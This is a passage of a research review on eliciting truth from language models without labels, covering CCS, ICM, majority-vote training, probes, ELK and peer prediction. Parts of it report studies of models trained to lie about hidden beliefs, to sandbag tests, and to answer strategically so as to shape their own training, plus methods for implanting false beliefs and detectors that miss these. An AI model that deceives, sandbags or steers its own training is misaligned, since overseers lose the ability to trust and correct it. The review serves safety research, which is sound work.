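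The methods did worse at detecting malicious computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the probe trained on number comparisons, whose training data did not change. That probe scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. CCS could reach 0.75 with the smaller model when the data were balanced.

Imbalance only partly explains the low scores. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that the unsupervised methods already did poorly on balanced data, partly because of competing features such as length. The score of 0.87 suggests that the larger model represents correctness in a fairly general way, since number comparisons have almost nothing in common with computer commands, but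 one result on one dataset is weak evidence.

### Questions without a right answer

Some questions are too hard for a model, and others have no correct answer. A good method should score both near the middle, so that a developer knows not to rely on the result. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value claims, such as one about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the political claims to remove anything that could be objectively right or wrong.

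They then measured how much of the variation in all the scores came from differences among the maths solutions:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the scores of the maths solutions, P for the scores of the political claims, and μ_G and μ_P for their averages. The table shows the measure's value for some invented scores. In each row, half the maths solutions score 1 and half score −1.

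| Scores of the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| Half 4, half 2 | 15% |

The first row is the ideal result. In the third row, the method's confidence is as high for political values as for arithmetic. The last row shows a different failure, in which the method mostly separates political claims from maths problems.

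Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method that used no labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%. If the maths and political scores have equal averages, a value below 60% means the political scores were spread at least 82% as widely as the maths scores. CCS mainly separated the two datasets. Bootstrapping judged the maths well but treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions, and it eventually marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

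A probe trained with labels did much better, but its labels included a target of 0.5 for every political claim. Unsupervised methods have no such target, and their objectives favor definite answers. The CCS confidence loss is highest when both outputs are 0.5, even though that is the right response to a question without an answer. ICM has to label every claim "True" or "False", and its score improves as the model assigns those labels higher probability. Bootstrapping likewise puts only definite labels into the next prompt. When neither label is correct, a consistent set of labels can still follow political leaning.

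The researchers acknowledge that the mixture of arithmetic and politics was artificial. It made the two datasets unusually easy to separate, so the bootstrapping result is more informative, because bootstrapping did not fail by separating them. A more realistic test would mix answerable and unanswerable questions on one subject.

### Combining many probes

Even if the most prominent direction doesn't represent truth, another might. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, whose directions were either random or the leading principal components.

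One way to combine the probes is by consensus. The method adds probes one at a time and compares each probe's labels with those of the ensemble so far. If they agree on more than half the examples, the probe gets a weight of 1; otherwise it gets −1, which reverses its labels. This stops probes that point in opposite directions from cancelling out, but it doesn't remove probes that track the wrong concept. If political leaning affects many of the probes, the consensus can reinforce it.

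The other way is to weight each probe by its performance on the easy labelled data:

weight ∝ e^(AUROC/0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on number comparisons gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of one that performs at chance. But alongside 127 probes that perform at chance, it would have only 55/(55 + 127) = 30% of the total weight.

Ensembles of principal components avoided the political-leaning error on LIAR, where every other method failed, but not the toxicity error on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, an ensemble of principal components weighted by the easy data judged the maths less accurately than the best methods did. The researchers conclude that ensembles sometimes help but are not reliable.

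They also rescaled the probes so that those with widely spread scores would not dominate, but this lowered accuracy on the problems with the professor. Cluster normalization made no appreciable difference on the same problems, although it had given Laurito and colleagues large gains when the text included a character's stated opinion. This may be because maths problems differ from one another much more than film reviews do, so the clusters may have reflected the content of the problems instead of the professor's choice.

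### What easy labels can rule out

Easy labels can also guide the training of a single probe. Canavan and colleagues added the loss on labelled number comparisons to the CCS loss on the hard task. CCS should find the concepts that are prominent in the hard data, and the easy labels should exclude the irrelevant ones. Combining them also helped only in some cases.

Easy labels can rule out a concept only if that concept disagrees with truth on the easy examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model should tell an ally whether a secret number is 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true answer is always the answer the game calls for, so if a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, the data can't show which of the two concepts it has learned.

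Conversations with rivals separate the true answer from the answer the game calls for. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true answers in rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the answers the game called for. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation identified the truth perfectly. They also had about twice as many training examples, but more conversations with allies would not remove the ambiguity in the first probe's labels, which follows from the design of the game. The prompt stated the secret number, so the test was easier than judging an unknown fact.

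The number comparisons have the same limitation. None of them involve politics or professors, so a probe that responds to both truth and political leaning can fit them perfectly. A better set of easy examples would include simple sums that a professor gets wrong, or obvious facts that embarrass each political side, but someone would first have to suspect that professors or politics might be a problem.

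More varied labels seem to help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B transfer well to the other four. But these probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so that model does have a general direction for truth, but finding it took labels from each domain. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other kinds of truth in pretrained models than in chat models, which is encouraging for unsupervised elicitation because it usually starts from a pretrained model.

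Probes trained on easy examples may also work poorly on harder ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements, counting tasks, and sums with up to three operations. The probes were much less accurate on statements that took a few steps to check, and most GSM8K problems also take a few steps.

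The layer also mattered. Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on those facts from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they got negated facts almost exactly backwards. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Probes could detect truth about arithmetic only later in the network. Canavan and colleagues used a layer chosen for CCS, so another layer might have suited the number-comparison probe better. But Poulis and colleagues studied models trained to follow instructions, and the best layers in a pretrained model could differ.

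### What the tests leave out

Canavan and colleagues did not test any fine-tuning methods, and they used bootstrapping in place of ICM. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to the fine-tuned models and assistants that Wen and colleagues trained on ICM's labels. Fine-tuning on labels that follow political leaning would probably teach the model to follow it too, but how strongly is unknown.

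The results are also weak evidence about majority-vote rewards, because those methods let the model write out its reasoning, and a model that works through a GSM8K problem has less need to rely on a professor's opinion. The results on computer commands suggest that larger models may also do better.

Some obvious repairs remain untested. For example, a developer could use zero-shot predictions to estimate which examples are correct and then build a more balanced training set from them. Canavan and colleagues mention this possibility but warn that competing concepts or unanswerable questions could make the estimates inaccurate.

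### Failures that nobody notices

The researchers discovered these failures because they had golden labels for every dataset except the political value claims, which have no right answers. A developer with only unlabelled LIAR statements would not notice the problem, because labels that follow political leaning could still score well on ICM's objective, and a CCS probe that tracks political leaning could have a low loss.

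Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about uses such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could assemble a reliable set of test cases for such a task, so a faulty detector might go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe. They recommend testing new methods on labelled datasets, including their own, that have the same difficulties as the intended use. They add that a method could pass these tests and still fail on a real task because of some other difficulty.

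Developers can also run a partial check without labels by asking the model a different question about the same data. On LIAR, they could ask about both political leaning and factual correctness, then compare the answers. If the two sets of answers were nearly identical, the wording of the question would have too little influence. But the check works only for concepts that someone thinks to ask about, and people may be unable to detect some of the features that mislead a model.

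## What happens when the model is consistently wrong?

When a model is consistently wrong, training it on its own consistency makes it more certain of the error, even if the signal tracks the right concept. This training can remove only errors that vary from one answer to the next.

### What voting can fix

Suppose every question has two possible answers. On 70% of the questions, each answer that the model samples is right with probability 0.8. On the other 30%, it is right with probability 0.3. A single sample is then right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of the time. Taking the majority of several samples changes the accuracy as follows:

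| Samples per vote | Questions with probability 0.8 | Questions with probability 0.3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 69.2% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| 31 | 99.99% | 1.0% | 70.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Voting averages out the scattered errors on the first group, but the errors on the second group are systematic, so a larger vote picks the wrong answer more reliably. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches 70%. It is slightly higher with nine samples only because the right answer still wins some votes on the second group by chance, which happens less often with more samples.

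Training on large votes would raise this model's single-answer accuracy from 65% to about 70%, but it would also make the model certain of a wrong answer on the remaining 30% of questions. Disagreement among its samples gave some warning on those questions before training, but the trained model's samples would agree on every question, so agreement would no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones.

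### A wrong favourite or an unlucky sample

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways in which a majority vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may itself be wrong, which they call population-majority bias. Or the sample may happen to favour some other answer, which they call finite-rollout variation. With two possible answers, the probability that the pseudo-label is wrong is:

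U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

B is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the probability that the vote picks the other answer. With nine samples, the first group of questions above has B = 0 and V = 0.020, so U is also 0.020. The second group has B = 1 and V = 0.099, so U = 1 − 0.099 = 0.901. Sampling variation therefore raises U when the model's most likely answer is right and lowers it when that answer is wrong.

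If m is the number of samples and ρ the probability that one sample is right, V has an upper limit:

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

For ρ = 0.3 and 64 samples, the limit is exp(−5.12), or 0.6%. More samples soon make V negligible but have no effect on B. Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting or correcting this bias generally requires outside supervision, because a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

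The paper's method deals only with errors that arise by chance in sampling. It trains the model on pairs of solutions, one that agrees with the majority and one that doesn't, and updates the model more cautiously when the majority is small. It also stores the solutions to a problem once all the samples agree, and trains on them again if a later vote favors a different answer. This helps the model retain correct answers, but it would preserve a unanimous wrong answer just as well.

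They tested the method on five models with up to 7 billion parameters and six benchmarks. It did at least as well as the best of three other label-free methods in 22 of the 30 combinations. The paper counts 24, but that includes two in which every method collapsed. The improvement over majority-vote training was often small. On MATH-500, for example, majority-vote training raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 40.3% to 57.4%, and the new method raised it to 58.4%.

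One of the two collapses shows the bias almost in isolation. Qwen2.5-1.5B could solve almost none of the AIME 2025 problems, so nearly all its majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, the share of samples that agreed with the majority rose to almost 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

The first vote does not always determine the outcome, because practice on one problem can change the answers to others. Wang and colleagues found that trained models solved some problems that the initial majority had got wrong. After training, Llama also failed to solve about 10% of the MATH-500 problems that its initial majority had got right.

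### When right answers vanish from the vote

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracks individual problems to find when such losses happen. The "extinction window" is a short period early in training when the right answer still wins some votes. Once a wrong answer wins regularly, the reward suppresses the right one until it disappears from the samples.

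The experiments used three small models and four mathematics benchmarks, with 64 samples per vote. For each problem, the researchers compared accuracy at the first three checkpoints with accuracy at the last five. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, they classed 53.8% of the problems as degraded and 0.2% as learned. The figures were 13.8% and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the problems.

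These categories make training look worse than it is. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points, but it counts as learned only if accuracy starts below 15% and reaches at least 50%. A problem that improves from 30% to 100% is therefore classed as "stable". The Llama figures also conflict. The breakdown by problem implies a final accuracy of at most about 31%, but the paper reports 52.1%.

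Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. Some decline was inevitable, since the researchers chose problems that it ended up getting wrong. But the decline began early, and Llama rarely recovered on a problem once it had become worse at it.

One warning sign that doesn't require labels is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It is high while the model's samples are split among several answers and drops when one answer becomes dominant. For Llama on MATH-500, 41.1% of samples were correct while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% were correct after it dropped.

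The proposed safeguard, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while majority answers are still changing and gives a small reward to common minority answers. It also skips many updates on problems where one answer has won after a contest. The table gives average accuracy on the four benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Majority voting | With TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
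| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

With Llama on MATH-500, 28.0% of problems showed a marked decline under TTRL-Guard, compared with 60.2% without it. But the share of learned problems rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, and the share that the model always got wrong barely changed, from 36.4% to 35.2%. TTRL-Guard mainly preserves right answers that the model already gives fairly often. It works best when initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%, and its settings need tuning for each dataset, which normally requires labels.

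### Do larger models make fewer consistent errors?

Larger models make fewer errors, but the reduction is mostly in errors that vary between samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a model's wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions for Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Voting can therefore correct fewer errors in a larger model.

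Consistency is also useless for detecting these errors. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, a detector based on disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.88 for scattered errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The second figure follows almost directly from the definition, since the samples don't disagree. A supervised probe on the model's activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, with 0.79 compared to 0.92 for scattered ones, which is more surprising. The model's internal state apparently contains less evidence of an error when the model always makes it.

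### Misconceptions in the training text

Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may cause some self-consistent errors, but they did not test this. Such a misconception would be especially hard for ICM. If thousands of documents repeat the same false claim and draw the same conclusions from it, labels consistent with the claim will be easy to predict from one another. The misconception would also be prominent in the model's representation of the subject.

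TruthfulQA seems to test this, since its questions cover common misconceptions. A good score shows that a model can choose the correct answer over a popular mistake, even though it was trained to imitate human text. ICM's score is weaker evidence because the answer key influenced ICM's consistency rule.

People could write TruthfulQA's answer key only because someone had already exposed the misconceptions it tests, so the pretraining text probably contains the corrections as well as the mistakes. The benchmark can't show what happens with a false belief that almost everyone shares, because the people who write answer keys would share it too and would mark the error as correct. A low score could mean either that the model believes the misconception or that the method found what people commonly say instead of what the model takes to be true.

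### Beliefs that researchers implanted

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a false belief themselves, so they know exactly what is wrong. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated a false fact as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents together with ordinary web text. They did this separately for 24 false facts, one of which was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

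Most of the beliefs survived attempts to expose them. Warning the model that its training had included something false, and asking it to reason from first principles, made only a slight difference. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions that the false fact caused, but the trained model usually defended its position. Longer reasoning also had little effect in tests with Qwen3-32B, which seldom changed its position partway through its reasoning.

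Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. The probe classified most of the implanted false facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues did not test CCS or ICM, but both methods look for the model's general notion of truth, so they would probably also classify the implanted facts as true.

A stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B used probes trained on labelled examples that included other implanted falsehoods. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. These detections don't prove that the model represented the claims as false, because the probes may have responded to quirks of the synthetic documents.

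False beliefs instilled by training were weakest when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Comparing the two answers would reveal the conflict. Consistency can therefore help against a false belief that conflicts with much of what the model has learned, but it helps little against a plausible one that doesn't.

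In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, most of them false, so that it would treat any fact in a special part of the prompt as true. To look for internal signs of doubt, they converted activations from the middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model received a false fact, but nearly absent in the trained model. A model trained on documents about one false fact also showed little sign of doubt about that fact, while its activations still represented other false facts as false.

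The absence of these words is only indirect evidence of belief. The model that took its facts from the prompt abandoned them under pressure more often than models trained on a single fact. Still, a developer who searched its activations for signs of error would have found almost none.

### Moral judgments

It is less clear what counts as a false belief in moral judgments, so benchmarks usually measure agreement with people. Alizadeh and colleagues ran ICM on everyday judgments from Norm Bank and short moral scenarios from ETHICS. Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard to follow. Annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain labelled most of the ETHICS scenarios, and the dataset's creators discarded cases on which the annotators disagreed. High accuracy on either benchmark therefore means that ICM reproduced views that were common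 among its participants or annotators.

ICM improved accuracy most on the everyday morality part of ETHICS, from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral-7B. It improved accuracy least on the utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. In one example, a younger brother either giggles through a game of hide-and-seek or gets tired enough to nap without whining. Accuracy on these questions rose from 52% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76% to 82% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

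Coherence and agreement with human annotators don't show that the labels are morally right. In a society that took slavery for granted, most texts would treat it as normal, and labels that reflected this view could be highly coherent. A model pretrained on those texts might reproduce the view, and its labels might closely match those of annotators of the time.

To test for social bias, Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities into 8,094 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay". They counted every failure to affirm a statement as an error. Pretrained models given no examples had an error rate of 12.0%, compared with 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM. ICM's improvements were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

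The test can't distinguish less bias from a stronger tendency to answer "True". A method that labelled every statement "True" would make no errors, and ICM tends towards uniform labels when its consistency rules are too weak. The test would be more informative if it included statements that a fair-minded person would reject. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be accurate, since women don't have a legal right to equal pay everywhere. All the models did much better when the statements said that people *should* have a right.

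### The values of particular groups

Survey results provide a clearer standard for predicting what a group believes. Mahbub and colleagues had ICM label claims about how most people in a country or an American political group would answer a question. With the largest Llama model, label accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. It was about 90% for Democrats and Republicans but only 76% for Independents, who disagree more among themselves.

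ICM's labels matched golden labels on average, but results varied widely between populations. When the researchers used the labels as examples in prompts, predictions improved greatly for Turkey and Jordan. They did not improve significantly for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents, and they got worse for Brazil. The researchers suspect that the pretraining text represents some populations poorly.

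Political bias also shrank but did not disappear. Another model rated open-ended answers from 0 to 5 on how well they represented a political group. ICM's examples raised the score for Republicans from 2.80 to 3.88 and the score for Democrats from 4.75 to 4.80, which narrowed the gap from 1.95 points to 0.92.

These surveys treat a country's most common answer as its view, so even perfect labels would leave out everyone who disagrees. A model trained on those labels could express the majority view more consistently while representing the country's range of opinion less accurately.

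Mahbub and colleagues then tried to correct the results for the three countries where ICM did worst. Four times per country, they took the question ICM was least certain about, fixed its label to the survey answer, and ran the search again. For Nigeria, these four labels raised accuracy by more than 30 points, to 70%. Fixing the labels of four randomly chosen questions gave only 42%.

The coherence score fell as accuracy rose. The search had originally found labels that were more consistent with each other but described Nigerian opinion less accurately. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers used one random seed and chose countries with poor initial results, which might have improved somewhat on a second run anyway. Asking about the least certain labels could also miss errors made with high confidence.

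### What can correct a consistent error?

New evidence can correct a false belief if it changes what the model has learned. An oven test would answer the question about the cakes, and training on many such results could reverse the effect of the synthetic documents. Arguments in a conversation are a less reliable way to correct a false belief, as the debates with Claude 4 Sonnet showed.

A differently trained model can also help, since its errors may be different. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore added a probe on a second model's activations. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B's science answers. Larger second models from another family tended to help most, but the probes needed labels. Models trained on much the same human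 text may also share its misconceptions, which would make their agreement misleading.

An outside check is more reliable when it doesn't depend on any model's judgment. If a model always answers that Arnel had four pencils in each of his ten boxes, a short program can multiply the two numbers and compare the result with the 50 pencils the problem requires. No such program exists for Nigerian opinion, so the correction had to come from asking people.

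## What happens when the model answers strategically?

When a model can give the right answer but strategically gives a different one, consistency training can reinforce the false answer, because deliberately false answers can be as consistent as true ones. Probes can sometimes recover the right answer from such a model, but they work best when trained on labeled data.

### A reporter that imitates people

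Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. An added component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer correctly when they can't tell what happened.

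At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". If people label even a few of the training scenes wrongly, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

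Checking a statement against its negation, as CCS does, can't distinguish a model that reports what it knows from one that reports what people would believe, since someone who believes the diamond is safe also denies that it is gone. Comparing answers about different situations is a stronger check. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with its own camera so that the diamond seems safe. Some plans share a harmless-looking feature that raises the chance of tampering to 49%, which the predictor represents but people don't know. The diamond then looks safe in about 50% of these plans.

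The human simulator divides those cases evenly between the two explanations that people would consider, reporting a successful defence in about 25% of the plans and tampering in about 25%. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two events were unrelated, it would report both in about 0.25 × 0.25 = 6% of the plans. The direct translator reports a defence in 1% and tampering in 49%, without this negative correlation, so the correlation is a sign of a human simulator.

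Christiano and colleagues doubt that checks like this are enough. Training against a set of checks favours any reporter that passes them, and they suspect that some false account will always pass, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They add that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some check may make honest answers the easiest to compute.

### Penalties on the wrong kind of reporter

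Another approach is to penalize complexity. This should favour the direct translator, which needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the mapping grows with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or physical fields, the rule for counting the people in it may be more complicated than a model of how a person would count them.

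A penalty on computation time has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to draw its own inferences from the video. With hard enough training questions, translation might take less computation, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

The idea that most excited the researchers was to examine *why* a reporter is consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor's own state links the two moments, while the human simulator's answers fit because it searched for an account that people would find plausible. The proposal remains vague because it doesn't define a "reason" in a way that a program could use.

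The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a winning proposal, one of 197 entries in early 2022, to penalize abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, for example, a robber might put a false picture in front of the camera a little faster each time. Once the switch fits between two frames, the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the theft is almost identical to the one before. But the predictor's internal state may not change smoothly either. If it stores sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change that greatly alters the meaning.

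The largest group of winning proposals would reward a reporter for giving answers that are useful to another AI. The human simulator gives the same answers about any two situations that look alike on camera, so its answers should contain less information than an honest reporter's. But answers can carry information without being true. Requiring consistent answers makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

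These counterexamples all describe the worst case, so they show that a method could fail without showing that failure is likely. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

Some experimental evidence suggests that probes confuse truth with what people expect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a dataset that separates the two by telling the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expects a false statement. The paper reports that many probes designed to detect lies did not generalize to this dataset.

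### Where the false answer arises

A model may give false outputs while its activations still represent the truth, in which case a probe might recover it. A model may also have information that developers will train it on the labels it produces. In a third case, several copies of one model may judge one another's answers and agree on a false one. Researchers have studied the first case the most because they can train a model to produce false outputs.

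In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt was trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models from eight pretrained ones and 12 datasets.

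The hardest test imitated a developer who can check only easy questions and only when the model is truthful. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. They measured how much of the hidden knowledge each probe recovered:

knowledge recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor of 0.53 came from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The best probe, which learned from labelled contrast pairs, scored 0.79, or about 75% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. The unsupervised probes did less well:

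| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | 75% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The right-hand column shows CCS and PCA used as intended, on all the available data without labels. The middle column uses only questions on which the model was truthful, and selecting those questions is a form of outside judgment. CCS and PCA rarely learn to follow the model's false output, whereas supervised probes often do in the later layers. Mallen and colleagues conclude that this is the two methods' advantage, and that they do not benefit from being unsupervised.

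CCS was also sensitive to changes in the question template. With Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% of the hidden knowledge when every question used the same template and none when the templates varied. The best supervised probe's recovery fell only from 87% to 83%.

A more modest goal is to detect an untrustworthy answer without finding the right one. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were for new questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, without any examples of Bob's errors.

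These results are encouraging, and go further than the tests of CCS with misleading prompts because the models were trained to make errors. But Bob's errors follow simple rules, and training did not reward the models for hiding the truth from a probe. The same training taught them to answer correctly for Alice, which may have kept the truth easy for a probe to find.

### Models trained to hide what they know

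Later tests used models trained to deny something they know. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim or learned to repeat it as a reflex. They reviewed seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Past successes and failures at detecting lies are therefore hard to interpret.

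The written reasoning of 13 newly built models reveals their hidden beliefs. One was trained to believe that the user is female. When it translates into French a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery, it uses feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer and then denies knowing it.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told the original models to lie, detectors based on activations or answer probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, two existing detectors fell to 0.50 and 0.52. A new probe, which reads the activations after someone asks the model whether it lied, scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning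 revealed the belief.

That selection is hard to avoid. Proving that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection, so researchers can build reliable tests only from lies they can already detect in some setting. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence. The probe that succeeded in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals needed labelled examples of the misleading answers.

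Models can also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming on a test, which is called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team classified one model correctly when it could study only the models' outputs and activations, and two when it could also train them. Probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models but also wrongly flagged harmless ones.

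Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that a model had hidden it. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test brought both underperforming models back to full performance. Examples from other tests did not work. The same training also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform on cue may be easier to restore than models that underperform strategically without such training.

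### When a model labels its own training data

Label-free methods have no external correct answers, so their training signal comes from the model itself. A model that understood this could, in principle, choose its answers to influence its future training. If its false answers followed a simple rule, they could be free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another. Training would then strengthen them, just as it strengthens an honest mistake that the model always makes, and the consistency score would be equally good in both cases.

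Strategic answering is less of a concern for ICM as researchers have used it so far. They usually start with a pretrained model that hasn't yet had any reinforcement learning, which might give it goals of its own. The model also judges each claim in a single word, so it can't use written reasoning to plan. Neither condition guarantees that a more capable model won't answer strategically. Majority-vote training, unlike ICM, lets the model reason at length.

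Canavan and colleagues explicitly exclude scheming models from their tests, and the ICM experiments used models with no known reason to mislead. Researchers could test the danger by running ICM on models like the ones Cooney and colleagues built, then checking whether the labels match the model's hidden belief or its public denial.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction tries to remove the reason to mislead. It comes from economics, where researchers use it to reward honest reports that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, which can be much weaker, estimates how probable one participant's answer is before and after it sees another's. The participant whose answer the expert saw, called the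 source, earns the improvement:

Sₛ = Σₜ Σⱼ [log Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pⱼ(Aₜ)]

Here Aₛ is the source's answer, Aₜ is the answer the expert has to predict, and Pⱼ gives expert j's probabilities. For an expert with coherent probabilities, the term in brackets is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of agreement. Because the second term is subtracted, a source earns nothing for helping the expert predict what the expert already expected.

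Suppose two models answer the pencil problem with "four" or "five". The expert at first considers both answers equally likely, and it knows that honest answers agree 80% of the time. The source then earns log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the other answer matches and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it doesn't. The average scores depend on how both models behave:

| Behaviour | Source's average score |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.19 |
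| Only the source reverses its answer | −0.64 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.19 |
| Both always say "five", and the expert expects it | 0 |
| Both always say "five", and the expert doesn't adjust | 0.47 |

A model that lies alone loses heavily. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. Theorem 1 proves this for participants and experts who share the same prior beliefs, and also proves that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. But it doesn't rule out other equilibria, including ones with the same payoff. In the example, two models that both reverse their answers earn as much as two honest ones, and neither gains by becoming honest alone. When the expert is a language model, honesty may earn more than reversal if true answers fit together better in its training text.

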